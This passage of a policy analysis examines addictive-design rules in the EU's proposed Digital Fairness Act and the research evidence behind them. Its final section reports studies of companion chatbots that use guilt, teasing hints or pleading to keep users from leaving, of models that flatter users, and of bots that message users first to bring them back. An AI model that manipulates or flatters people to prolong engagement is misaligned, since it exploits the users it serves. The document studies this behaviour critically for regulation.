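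A second mechanism is the unpredictable reward. Most posts in a feed are forgettable, but occasionally one is very funny or comes from a close friend, and the user cannot tell which swipe will bring it up. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues showed that pigeons peck fast and persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks. Critics of social media think feeds work in the same way. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* lists these "variable rewards" alongside infinite scrolling and streaks as triggers that companies exploit. The European Parliament's 2023 resolution also named "pull-to-refresh", the downward swipe that reloads a page, according to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026). An app without endless scrolling could still offer an unpredictable reward with each reload.

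A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day. The number is worth nothing outside the app, but losing it hurts more the longer the streak gets. Someone who would skip an evening on day 3 may open the app during a family dinner on day 300. Some streaks add social pressure. On Snapchat, a streak between two friends continues only if both send something every day, so a person who stops also ends the friend's streak.

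Notifications bring people back after they have left. Many are useful because they respond to something the user did, for instance by announcing a reply to a message or the delivery of a parcel. Others are unrelated to anything the user did, such as a notice that a video is popular nearby or that an acquaintance has posted for the first time in a while. Parliament's resolution called these "recapture notifications". The leaked draft reportedly covered them, but it is unclear whether the published list does. If it does not, an authority could still try to bring them under the general test.

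These mechanisms explain what designers hope to achieve. Whether the features in fact cause compulsive use is a question for experiments.

### Whether the article covers personalised recommendation

A recommendation system predicts what each user will watch or read and orders the feed accordingly. It may do more than any other feature to keep people in an app, since they would soon stop scrolling through dull posts. The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health-law institute at Harvard, lists personalised feeds and autoplay among the features that companies engineer to hold users' attention, and adds that AI lets a service adapt in real time to each person's preferences and vulnerabilities.

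EU institutions have often treated algorithmic recommendation as an addictive design feature. Parliament included it in its 2023 list. The Commission's DSA case against TikTok covers personalised recommender systems, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In early 2025 the Commission was also considering a right to opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations as part of the DFA, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*.

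Yet neither Domínguez de Olazábal's description of the published article nor Eastmoney's list of the features in the draft includes recommendation. The Commission may have thought another rule unnecessary, because the DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. It may also have wanted to avoid the difficulty of separating personalisation that encourages compulsive use from personalisation that helps people find what they came for, as when a shop suggests the right size of shoe.

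Most likely, the named features do not include recommendation as such, but a particular recommendation system could meet the general test if the list only gives examples. A system that learns which clips keep a user watching after midnight and shows more of them at that hour would be a strong candidate, while one that ranks news by subject would not.

Suppose an app replaces its endless personalised feed with pages of twenty posts and a "more" button. Scrolling is no longer uninterrupted, so the company needs no switch for it, but the recommendation system still chooses the twenty posts most likely to make the user press the button. If the list of features is closed, Article 17 requires nothing more of the company. An authority could then object only if the page break were a sham that breached Article 29, for instance if it appeared after every 500 posts.

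### Four more hard cases

The streak in a language-learning app is a listed feature with a respectable purpose. Many people download such an app because they want a daily habit and know they will not keep one up unaided. Five minutes of Spanish a day is hardly excessive, and a company could say that its streak encourages persistence. But some learners end up doing the easiest lesson available just before midnight to keep the streak rather than to learn. If the list is binding, the app must let users switch the streak off, whatever its educational value. If an authority must also apply the general test, the outcome would depend on evidence about how people use the streak. Treating the list as binding is the broader reading, and it would inconvenience learners little, since those who like the streak could leave it on.

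The leaked draft's wording on notifications unrelated to the user's own activity would cover a breaking-news alert about an earthquake, unless choosing to receive alerts counts as activity. The general test gives a more sensible answer. A newspaper that warns readers of a flood wants to inform them, and no reasonable person would expect the warning to cause compulsive reading. A celebrity teaser that an app sends because the reader has not opened it for two days is different, even though it arrives through the same channel. A rule covering all unrelated notifications would treat both alike.

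An album that the listener has chosen should fall outside the article, even though a music app literally autoplays its songs. People often listen while cooking or working, and a silence after every track would defeat the purpose of the service. The case is different when the album ends and the app continues with songs the listener did not choose, because the app has then removed the stopping point that the listener's choice had created. Even so, background listening takes less attention than video, and an authority would have trouble calling three hours of it compulsive.

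On any sensible reading, Article 17 does not cover television cliffhangers, because they are part of the story and no setting could switch them off without changing the programme. If a streaming service automatically starts the next episode ten seconds after a cliffhanger, the article covers the automatic start, because the service has added it to the story. The service would have to let viewers turn it off.

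### The same term in the KIDS Act

Both proposals use the term "addictive design", but Fernandes and Palumbo note that the KIDS Act protects children, whereas the DFA covers consumers of any age.

The overlap is nonetheless large. Galissaire wrote in September, before the Commission published the DFA, that people expected it to address many of the design practices the KIDS Act targets. The Commission could have amended existing laws but chose a standalone regulation for children, which she thinks adds a layer to an already dense set of rules.

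EU laws normally define their terms only for their own purposes, so a feature could count as addictive under one act but not the other, even if both use the same term. A difference could make sense because children find it harder to stop than adults do, and a feature may foreseeably produce compulsive use in a 12-year-old but not in a 40-year-old. The Commission's guidance on minors under the DSA already has a longer list than the one reported for Article 17. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the guidance recommends that platforms disable "read receipts" and posts that disappear after a while by default, as well as streaks, autoplay and push notifications.

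Unintended differences between the definitions would be harder to justify. If one act covered "uninterrupted scrolling" and the other "infinite scrolling", a company with users of all ages would have to work out whether a feed with an occasional pause met both descriptions. Amendments to either proposal could make the definitions differ more.

### Whether the definition is circular

The think tank ITIF rejects the whole category. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, said in ITIF's statement that addictive design is "made-up" and that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. He also argued that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use merely raises the question of whether much engaging media, from books to television, is addictive.

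Strictly speaking, the definition is not circular, because "compulsive" has its own meaning. Someone acts compulsively if they carry on despite wanting or having decided to stop, even if no doctor would diagnose them with a disorder. Similarly, a law can define a poison as a substance that causes illness or death, because doctors can recognise illness without first knowing what counts as a poison. The DSA's preamble refers to interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", which leaves room for argument about diagnosis. Article 17 uses the label "addictive" but tests for a pattern of use, so it can apply even without a recognised disorder.

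"Excessive" is much more vulnerable to Grady's criticism, because the word means nothing without a standard. Two hours of video a day may be too much for a student before an exam and harmless for someone recovering from an operation. If officials set the standard, they would be deciding how adults should spend their free time. The word becomes workable if the standard is the user's own intention, so that use is excessive when it regularly lasts longer than the person intended. Researchers can ask people how long they plan to stay and compare their answers with how long they do. Lawmakers could write that standard into the article.

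The best reply to the comparison with books and television is that Article 17 is about features of a service, which a company can separate from the content. Removing autoplay from an app, for example, leaves the videos unchanged. Suspense can keep people reading a thriller later into the night than they intended, but removing it would make a different book. A printed book also has chapter endings and a last page, and its publisher cannot watch readers and rearrange the plot when their attention drifts.

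This reply works less well for television. Broadcasters have run one programme straight into the next for decades, and commercial channels earn more when people keep watching. Albert, Sax and Helberger trace addictive patterns to "engagement-driven business models". *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), similarly distinguishes design that aims to keep people scrolling from design that aims to provide the best possible service. Commercial television would often count as addictive by both standards. Unlike social media, a traditional broadcast is the same for everyone and cannot respond to a single viewer. This difference is real, but it is one of degree and shrinks as television moves to apps.

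In February, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposed a test that relies less on disputed words. Under it, the law would presume addictive design to be unfair when it removes "disengagement cues", meaning signals that prompt people to stop, or uses emotional profiling. It is easier for an authority to check whether a feed has an end than to decide whether someone's scrolling is compulsive. But the test would miss streaks, which remove no stopping cue and need no emotional profile, and it would catch a music app that keeps playing after an album ends. Combining the two approaches would help. The law could name the design techniques and let a company show that, in its service, they do not keep people longer than they intend.

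How precise the definition needs to be also depends on the duties it triggers. As long as the only duty is to offer a switch, a music service covered by mistake has to add one setting. If Parliament required the features to be off by default, that service's music would stop at the end of the album for every listener who had not changed the settings.

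## Whether these features cause compulsive use

People who call an app addictive may mean that some users develop a clinical addiction to it, that many users spend more time on it than they want to, or that a particular feature, such as autoplay, keeps them there. Each claim needs its own evidence. A diagnosis of gaming disorder doesn't identify which feature of the game kept the patient playing, and even if an experiment shows that autoplay adds 20 minutes to an evening's viewing, users may not regret the extra time. Article 17 is based on the assumptions that a good deal of use is unwanted and that the features it covers are part of the cause. It does not depend on a medical diagnosis.

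### Whether social media addiction is a disorder

Doctors diagnose mental disorders using two main manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, eleventh edition (ICD-11). Both list gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, meaning one that involves no drug, but they differ on video games. Under ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, people have gaming disorder if they have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and carry on despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair their lives and normally last at least 12 months. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study.

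Neither manual contains a diagnosis of social media addiction. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song write in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) that researchers in different disciplines still disagree about how to define it. Patrick Grady of the think tank ITIF is therefore right that it is not a recognised disorder. He also says that it "cannot be diagnosed" and that there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction.

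In Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues' *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte* (2026), a collection of expert statements from two days before the proposal, the psychologist Fabian Hutmacher writes that a small minority of users meet the criteria that doctors apply to alcohol or drug dependence. He thinks the word "addiction" suggests a loss of control that most people do not experience. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, found that 18% of 380 American Instagram users agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

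The lack of an official diagnosis is weaker evidence than ITIF suggests. Psychiatrists revise their manuals slowly, and the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling into its chapter on addictions only in 2013, long after clinics had begun to treat gamblers. A future edition might add social media, but that would not settle whether the features are to blame, because a diagnosis describes how a patient behaves. Two patients with gaming disorder, for example, may play very different games.

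Grady's point about causes is stronger. Experiments on social media and video services mostly measure time spent, habits and mood, and do not count how many people become ill. A trial that did so would have to expose healthy people to a feature for months and wait for some to develop a disorder, which few ethics committees would allow. Lawmakers who insist on clinical proof that autoplay causes addiction are therefore unlikely to get it.

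In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. The jury decided one plaintiff's case under American negligence law, so the verdict provides little evidence of how often such harm occurs or which feature causes it.

### How much of people's use is unwanted

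Economists can avoid the diagnostic dispute because they define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. A habit forms when using an app today makes a person use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem exists when people use an app more than they planned to.

Habits increase the effect of weak self-control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that temptation adds 30 minutes to someone's scrolling every day, and that each extra hour on one day leads to 20 extra minutes the next. The extra time builds up until it levels off at 45 minutes a day, of which 30 come from temptation and 15 from habit.

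Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both parts in a 2020 field experiment, published as *Digital Addiction* (2022) in the *American Economic Review*. They recruited 1,933 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. Their total for "social media" covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so it also includes ordinary browsing.

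To test for habit formation, researchers paid a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut their app use below its earlier level. During the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Money alone could explain that drop, but six weeks after the payments had stopped, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of about 8%. One would expect a lasting reduction like this if use is partly a habit.

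To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random selection of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Limits took effect the next day, and the tool blocked an app once its time ran out. Participants didn't have to set a limit and earned nothing for doing so, but 89% set one, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests they were dissatisfied with how they used their phones.

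The economists then used a mathematical model to estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This figure is less certain than the 16% because it depends on the model's assumptions. But the true share could well be above 16%. Participants tended to underestimate their future use, so many probably set looser limits than they needed, and some versions of the tool let them override a limit at once.

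Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 40% wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% did not want to change it at all.

Symptom questionnaires can easily exaggerate the problem. In the same survey, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% showed at least one of the more severe signs. More than 70% checked their phone immediately on waking, which counted as a moderate sign. To diagnose addiction, a doctor would require several symptoms together and serious harm to the patient's life. This difference in thresholds probably explains much of the gap between the 41% here and the 2% that Anderson and Wood found, although this survey was about phones and theirs was about Instagram.

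Allcott and colleagues give several reasons to treat their estimates with caution. The experiment took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people spent more time on screens. The participants were volunteers, although the estimated effect of self-control problems rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. The participants' average age was 34, and none were under 18. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short videos, which may be harder to resist than the feeds of 2020. The problem could therefore be worse now, but the experiment did not test this.

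Some unwanted use happens because other people are on the platform, not because the user is tempted. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Bursztyn and others (2025), who found that users value social media as long as others use it, but that its overall effect on welfare is negative once researchers count the harm to non-users. A student may dislike an app but open it every day because her classmates arrange everything there. She would use it less if they did, and they may feel the same way. Her use is unwanted but not compulsive, so being able to turn off autoplay would not help her much.

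Personal circumstances matter too. Many participants in the survey said they used their phones to distract themselves from anxiety or personal problems. A lonely person may scroll for hours on a service with few of the features in Article 17. If loneliness causes both the distress and the scrolling, a survey correlation between the two will exaggerate the app's role. Random assignment solves this problem by spreading lonely people evenly across the groups.

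### Effects on wellbeing

Using an app less did not make people much happier. In the 2020 experiment, participants paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an overall measure of wellbeing, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The time limits raised the score by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly with either method. Participants did report fewer behaviours associated with addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones or using them longer than intended.

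Giving up a platform completely had similarly small effects. Allcott and colleagues reported that four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 experiment. In a 2025 experiment, they reported that five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related measure by about 0.05 standard deviations. The 2020 effect was roughly 25 to 40% as large as that of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

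These results do not support the claim that social media makes adults in general depressed. They also do not refute von der Leyen's remarks in Copenhagen about depression and self-harm, because she was speaking mainly of children, whom the 2020 experiment did not include. The average effect can be small even if a few people are severely affected. The reductions in use lasted for weeks, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of heavy use.

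A legislator can still object to unwanted use that doesn't make people less happy. Consumer law protects people against unwanted subscriptions whether or not the subscribers are depressed. Similarly, losing 48 minutes a day that someone had planned to use differently is a real loss, even if their mood recovers by the morning.

### Experiments on single features

To learn whether a particular feature causes compulsive use, researchers have to change that feature and leave the rest of the service as it was. Studies of total use cannot separate one feature's effect from another's.

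Brennan Schaffner and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the effect of turning off autoplay in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). They followed 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users, half of whom turned autoplay off, and compared their viewing with the six months before the study. Disabling autoplay cut viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions (runs of consecutive viewing) by 17 minutes. The pause between videos grew by about 24 seconds. The time between sessions did not change, so participants did not come back sooner to make up for the lost viewing.

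The pattern fits the theory that autoplay removes a stopping point. A 24-second pause takes up very little of an evening, but it seems to have given people enough time to decide to stop. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, Schaffner called Netflix's five-second countdown "hardly enough time" for viewers to reconsider why they had opened the service.

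The sample was small, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than 21 minutes. The participants also knew that autoplay was off, which may have made them more conscious of their viewing. Results from heavy viewers of long programmes may not apply to a short-video app, where clips last seconds and the user swipes to the next one.

In a much larger experiment, the best known on feed ranking, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months in 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms, but this may have been because the feed had become worse. It is doubtful that they were better off, because the chronological feeds also showed them more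 content from untrustworthy sources.

Ranking is among the features with the best evidence of an effect on time spent, but published accounts of Article 17 do not include it among the features the article names.

Removing a feature such as notifications completely can be worse for users than limiting it. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz et al., 2019) compared a group that received notifications in three batches a day with a group that received none. After two weeks, people who received batches felt more attentive and more in control of their phones. People who received none gained little and felt more anxious, partly because they feared missing something. The study covered all notifications, including messages from friends, whereas the leaked draft reportedly targeted only those unrelated to the user's own activity. Silencing only those should cause less anxiety,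 because fewer people worry about missing notifications such as those about a stranger's popular video.

The evidence on streaks is more about whether people continue an activity than how long they spend on it. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) found that people were more likely to carry on when an app displayed an unbroken streak than when it displayed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount before. A streak counter can therefore change behaviour just by how it presents a person's record. It can also lead people to stop once the streak ends. Neither effect proves compulsion, and some users, such as language learners, may welcome the first.

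Infinite scrolling is harder for outside researchers to study than autoplay. Netflix already lets customers turn off autoplay, so the Chicago researchers did not need the company's help. Few social networks let users replace an endless feed with numbered pages, and a researcher who built a substitute might also change loading times and the position of posts. The Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok can put people into "autopilot mode" concerns the design of the app as a whole, and TikTok disputes it. Hutmacher considers it proven that mechanisms such as occasional rewards keep people on platforms longer than they would like. His explanation is plausible, but it does not separate the effect of the endless feed from that of the videos in it. If people stayed just as long on a feed with a "more" button, the extra time would be due to the rewards rather than the endless scrolling.

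### Separating addictive features from enjoyable ones

People may watch for longer because the videos are better, so a longer session does not prove that a feature is addictive. Allcott and colleagues suggest treating a feature as addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. They call for more research on this distinction.

To apply this standard, researchers could turn a feature off for a random group and measure how use changes. After a few weeks, once participants had experienced both versions, the researchers would ask each of them which one they wanted for the following month. The question has to be about the future because someone in the middle of a series may always want the next episode now. Charging a small fee to change the setting would help show whether people mean what they say.

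| What happens when the feature is off | Users want it back | Users want it to stay off |
|---|---|---|
| Use falls | The feature is engaging | The feature is addictive in the economists' sense |
| Use does not fall | The feature is a convenience | The feature is a nuisance |

The Netflix experiment supports placing autoplay in the upper row, but its viewing figures do not show which column autoplay belongs in. The experiment with time limits shows that many people want to use certain apps less, but not which features they would rather be without.

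The same feature can belong in different cells for different people. A viewer who falls asleep in front of a series may want autoplay off, while a parent holding a baby may want it on. If 30% of users would rather be without a feature and 70% would miss it, the experiment supports giving people a choice rather than a ban. It doesn't settle which setting should be the default, because that also depends on whether people who want to change the setting would do so.

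### The evidence behind the Commission's proposal

The Commission writes in its explanatory memorandum that digital technologies allow unfair practices to affect consumers at scale, increasing the risks to their economic interests and "mental and physical wellbeing". It bases the case for new rules largely on the Fitness Check and on Parliament's calls for legislation. A review of existing directives cannot measure how features such as streak counters affect people, although it can find gaps in the law.

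The Commission also used the 2025 public consultation for its impact assessment, although it acknowledged in its *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act factual summary report* (2025) that the responses are not representative. Separately, it sent stakeholders two detailed questionnaires that asked for evidence of harm and covered "addictive" engagement features, according to *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*, a newsletter article that relies on MLex. The questionnaires can bring in useful data, especially from companies that would not otherwise publish it, but companies and campaigners both have an incentive to be selective about what they send.

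The impact assessment's best-known estimate is that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. The figure covers the whole package and would be the same if autoplay caused nearly all the lost time and streaks caused none, so it cannot justify regulating any one feature.

ITIF's criticism of this evidence is fair if the Commission meant to show that the features cause a disease. But ITIF itself notes that, according to the EU's own research, social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. This suggests that the Commission knew this and proposed the rule on other grounds. The 2020 experiment supports the narrower claim that many people use these services more than they want, and does so much better than a consultation could.

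The evidence that individual features cause compulsive use is reasonably good for autoplay on video services, where a direct experiment found that people watched less with it off, and there is a plausible mechanism. The evidence is weaker for notifications and streaks, which can be useful, and the studies of them did not measure unwanted time. For infinite scrolling, lawmakers would be relying mostly on theory and on evidence about apps as a whole. None of these experiments tested AI chatbots that simulate relationships, so the autoplay finding cannot be assumed to apply to them.

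### If "addiction" is the wrong word

Lawmakers could drop the word "addictive" from Article 17 and base the definition on users' own intentions without losing the reason for the rule. Researchers can measure how far use exceeds those intentions, as the experiment with time limits showed. A company could also no longer defend itself by pointing to the lack of a diagnosis.

The choice of words matters more in the DFA than it did in the DSA, which mentions "behavioural addictions" only in its preamble and, as DSA Observatory points out, not in Article 34 on systemic risks. Companies will test the meaning of the DFA's term in court. The label can also affect users. In a second part of their study, Anderson and Wood found that people who thought of their Instagram use as an addiction felt less able to control it. Because the DFA is meant to give people more control, it should avoid that label.

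Lawmakers need more evidence to ban a feature than to make companies let users turn it off. An off switch restricts companies only a little and doesn't affect users who like the feature, so good evidence of unwanted use and a plausible link to the feature should be enough. EU consumer law already requires only a likely distortion of behaviour, not proof of injury. A ban would take the feature away from people who like it, so lawmakers would need evidence that most users would rather be without it. No such evidence exists for streaks, for example, and even for autoplay the Netflix figures do not provide it.

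The large differences between people also favour rules that leave room for choice. Allcott and colleagues conclude that targeted tools, which let people select the support they need, may suit the problem better than broad, uniform measures. This argument is weakened by their finding that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. People who don't expect to spend too long on an app have no reason to look for a tool that limits their use. The surveys in the experiment also guided participants through setting their limits, and the researchers think that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

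Article 17 could improve the evidence. Once every large service had a switch for each feature, independent researchers could repeat the Netflix experiment on endless feeds and streaks without the companies' permission. Companies could produce results faster, because they already compare versions of their products on random groups of users. Allcott and colleagues want independent researchers to have broader access to platform data, through voluntary partnerships or legal requirements. Parliament and the Council could add a data-access requirement to Article 17 and oblige the Commission to consider the results before it extends the rules to another feature.

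## AI chatbots that simulate relationships

Article 17 puts some conversations with AI in the same category as autoplay and streaks because they can also encourage compulsive or excessive use. The comparison is limited, because a video service can remove autoplay and keep every video, but the friendly conversation that keeps someone talking to a chatbot may be the reason they installed it.

### What the article says about AI

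According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft gave users a right to switch off AI functions that simulate a personal relationship to keep them talking. Judging by Domínguez de Olazábal's summary, the published article has the same scope and remedy.

Under this wording, a system must simulate a personal relationship, and the simulation must encourage the user to continue. A companion chatbot that greets its user by saying it has waited all day meets both conditions. A museum chatbot that plays Napoleon for a school class imitates a person but does not act as the pupils' friend. A quiz bot that always offers one more question prolongs the session without simulating a relationship, so an authority would have to rely on Article 17's general test.

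Accounts of the draft suggest that the rule covers simulated relationships only when their purpose is to keep people talking. Under the general test, as Stanciuc paraphrases it, a company is also responsible for compulsive use that it could reasonably have foreseen. This difference matters more for AI than for autoplay, because engineers build autoplay deliberately, while a chatbot can become clingy during training without anyone intending it.

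### Companions, assistants and customer service

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a simulated relationship with a character that the user picks or invents and returns to each time. Eastmoney notes that continued interaction can affect how active an AI app's users are and how many of them pay. Companion apps are the clearest candidates for coverage under Article 17.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are harder to classify, because people use them mostly for work and information. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games and role play. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 1.9% came to nearly 50 million. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would introduce advertising on ChatGPT, which gives it the same reason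 as social networks to value users' time.

A rule about simulated relationships would apply to an assistant when it behaves like a companion, whatever the company calls it. The KIDS Act instead defines companions and general conversational chatbots separately. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, argues that this distinction matters little legally, because both categories carry the same duties and it is hard to predict where the boundary between them will fall. The DFA would be better without the distinction.

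Customer-service bots mostly fall outside the article. An apology for a late parcel is ordinary politeness, and the company usually wants the conversation to be short. Customers more often complain that they cannot get past the bot to a person. Before the Commission's proposal, Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* pointed out that EU consumers had no cross-sector right to demand human contact when dealing with a chatbot. The DFA's right to reach a human would fill that gap.

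Some service bots use emotional appeals. For example, when a customer tries to cancel a subscription, a bot called Sophie might reply that she will be sad to see them go. Because this simulated feeling is meant to keep the customer subscribed rather than to prolong the conversation, the proposed termination button and the ban on manipulative interfaces suit the case better than a switch for relationship-simulating AI.

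### How a chatbot keeps people talking

A persistent persona gives the chatbot a name, a manner and often a face and a life story. The underlying language model could produce a different character in every session, but keeping the same one makes the sessions feel like time with a single acquaintance, so deleting the app can feel like leaving someone.

Memory strengthens the effect. The software saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model processes before replying. Roeingh observes that a companion with details such as yesterday's argument, a favourite song or a recurring fear can seem to know the user. Memory also makes it harder to switch to a competitor, whose chatbot would have none of these details. But memory is useful for much more than attachment. For example, a chatbot without it would lack vital context when talking to a user who had disclosed suicidal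 thoughts the night before.

A model trained on human writing can easily produce expressions of affection such as "I missed you", even though it did nothing between sessions. Flattery is harder to notice, because the user may take it for good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe et al., 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

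Unprompted messages bring back users who have left. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first. A bot could follow up within 14 days of a conversation if the user had sent at least five messages, and it would stop if the user ignored the follow-up. Such messages work like the "recapture notifications" in Parliament's 2023 resolution, but seem to come from a friend.

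Researchers have studied the appeals chatbots make when a user says goodbye more directly than any other technique. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp audited six popular companion apps. They had an AI model play the user in 200 realistic conversations per app and end each one by saying it was leaving. Five of the apps responded to an average of about 37% of these farewells with some form of emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

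The replies followed six patterns. The companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, sounded hurt or dependent, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described its character physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tested these replies in four experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After a manipulative farewell, people sent up to 14 times as many messages as after a neutral one, partly because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary goodbye. The extra time amounted to minutes rather than hours. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not account for the difference.

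Participants who noticed the manipulation also said they were more likely to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies that want long-term subscribers therefore have some reason to avoid the crudest appeals. They have less reason to avoid hinting that the companion has something to show the user, because this tactic was more effective and provoked less resentment.

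Even without Article 17, an authority might be able to act against these farewells under the ban on manipulative interfaces or the blacklist's entry on nagging. The blacklist would probably not cover a companion chatbot that asks once whether the user has to go already, but it would cover one that keeps arguing while the user says goodbye three times.

Unprompted messages from chatbots raise a similar question because, according to Eastmoney, the draft blacklist included fake notices that somebody had contacted the user. The notification "Luna sent you a message" is accurate if the user knows that Luna is a chatbot, but it would be deceptive on a dating app whose users believe that Luna is a person.

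### Effects on loneliness and dependence

The farewell experiments measured people's behavior over minutes. To learn how a simulated relationship affects people over weeks, researchers have to randomly assign them to different chatbots and follow them for that long.

Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied 981 adults over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

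By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. The differences between the groups were small and mixed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions initially looked better than text for both loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

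The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is weak evidence that heavy use causes harm, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use and lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot for longer.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the behaviour that Article 17 describes. It reports randomised trials with 3,532 people in total. Participants talked to versions of the same language model that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees, some of them for four weeks. The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that makes one trait stronger or weaker as the model writes.

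The relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at first, but their appeal declined over the month. Meanwhile, people showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as wanting the chatbots more while liking them less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most enjoyment and attachment.

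Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the trials are good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour itself causes attachment. They do not show that participants became compulsive users, since the researchers mainly measured feelings and intentions and set the schedule of use themselves. The results also complicate the economists' test, under which a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance to be without it. Many participants might have chosen to keep the relationship-seeking version for another month even as they enjoyed it less. The test would then classify the behaviour as engaging, although the declining enjoyment is a reason for concern.

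Other experiments found benefits, mostly over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Participants who talked to a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after the sessions, largely because they felt heard. These experiments measured how lonely people felt at the moment, which can improve temporarily without their social lives improving.

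Longer trials with a proper comparison group are less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days and found no significant difference in social health between the groups. Li, Folk, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, had about 300 new university students write daily for two weeks to another student, to a supportive chatbot or in a journal. Writing to another student reduced loneliness, but writing to the chatbot did no better than writing in a journal.

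The most impressive benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which clinicians had helped to train, for four weeks on people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than among people on a waiting list. Participants also reported a bond with the chatbot comparable to that between patients and human therapists. A simulated relationship can therefore be part of an effective treatment, although a waiting list is a weak comparison and Therabot's developers had no commercial reason to prolong the conversations.

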